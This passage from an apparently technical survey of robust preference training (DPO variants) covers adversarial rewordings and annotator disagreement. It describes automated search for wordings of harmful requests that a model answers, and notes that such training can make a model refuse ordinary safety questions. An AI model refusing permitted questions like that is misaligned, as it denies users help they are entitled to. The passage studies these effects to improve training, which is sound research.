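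where y is the desired response to the original prompt. In a typical procedure, a search program or another language model looks for a version of a harmful request that the model answers, and training then teaches the model to refuse that version. As with images, any guarantee covers only the permitted changes, and the search may miss the worst one.

WDPO, a version of DPO by Xu and colleagues with a similar aim, uses transport distance. It adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes when the example changes slightly. This discourages the model from reversing its preference after a tiny alteration, but does little to prevent a reversal after a complete rewording.

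These methods assume that the desired response stays the same when the prompt changes. This is often reasonable for harmful requests, because a request for poison instructions is still harmful when written as a poem. The assumption fails when the change affects what is being requested. "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" and "Which cleaning products should I mix to make a toxic gas?" share most of their words, but the model should answer the first and refuse the second. If the method allows one to be changed into the other, training pushes the model to treat them alike, and it may start refusing ordinary safety questions.

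Sometimes only part of the response should stay the same. A refusal to a question in Spanish should be in Spanish, so the wording may vary but the decision to refuse must not.

The assumption that changing the input preserves the label can fail for comparisons too. Suppose annotators prefer a detailed explanation of photosynthesis to a short one. Adding "in one sentence" to the prompt reverses the correct preference, so a search over wordings that keeps the recorded label would create a wrong label, as attacks on images sometimes do. Hanselle and colleagues point out that prompts at deployment differ from those in training in topic, style, language and implicit standards. When the standards differ, the desired answer may differ too.

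### When annotators hold different standards

The corrections above assume that each comparison has one true label. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. Answer A gives direct instructions, and answer B recommends seeing a doctor. Annotators who value usefulness choose A, and those who value caution choose B. If 70% choose A, the recorded labels look the same as if A were better for everyone and 30% of the labels were errors.

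What the model learns depends on which explanation the developer assumes. The table shows each method's target probability of preferring A if the data contained only this comparison, with one label from each annotator.

| Method | Target probability for A |
|---|---|
| DPO | 70% |
| Robust DPO, η = 0.2 | 83% |
| Robust DPO, η = 0.3 | 100% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, ρ = 0.1 | 56% |

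Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B. Robust DPO assumes that a fraction η of the labels are flipped, and its target is the estimated true probability that A is preferred, (0.7 − η)/(1 − 2η). With η = 0.3, the target is 100%. This is right if the 30% who chose B made errors. If they are cautious people who prefer B, the correction removes their view from the data and the model learns that everybody prefers A.

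Ordinary DPO does not preserve the minority view in the model's answers either. To match a 70% preference, the margin must be ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B, relative to the reference model, by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that standard preference learning favours the majority in the training data and penalises minority opinions.

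Researchers differ over whether to call such disagreement noise. Kim and colleagues count human subjectivity as a source of noise, along with inconsistent annotators and mistaken judge models. They consider the true preference distribution inaccessible in practice and doubt that more data would remove the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues argue that preferences are so diverse and dependent on context that no single reward function can represent them. On this view, the burn example has no true label for a correction to recover.

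Asking the same annotators again can help separate the two explanations. If the 30% were random slips, an annotator would give the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If annotators held fixed standards, they would give the same answer both times. We can't run this check on a dataset with one label per comparison and no annotator identities. Extra labels from new annotators don't help, because both explanations predict a 70–30 split.

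The model's own margin is a weak substitute. Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per comparison. The average weight on "tie" was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most called the comparison a tie. These differences are small, though Cho and colleagues present them as evidence that the method captures human disagreement. "Tie" is also a poor description of the burn example, in which both groups may feel strongly.

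The experiments with flipped labels can't settle the matter, because the researchers created the errors themselves, and the large comparisons used a single judge model to score the answers. A method that erased a minority's standard would not score lower on such a test if the judge shared the majority's standard. Wu and colleagues suggest that Dr. DPO has an advantage on the original HH-RLHF data because the data already contains label noise, but disagreement between annotators could produce the same advantage.

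Some methods treat the groups separately. Xu and colleagues describe one that learns a reward function for each subpopulation and maximises the reward of the worst-off group, and another that minimises the largest DPO loss among groups the developer has identified. In the burn example, if the useful-answer group and the cautious group each count once, minimising the largest loss gives a target of 50%, whether the cautious group contains 30% of people or 3%. This avoids treating the minority's preferences as errors, but the developer still has to decide which groups to recognise and how much each should count.
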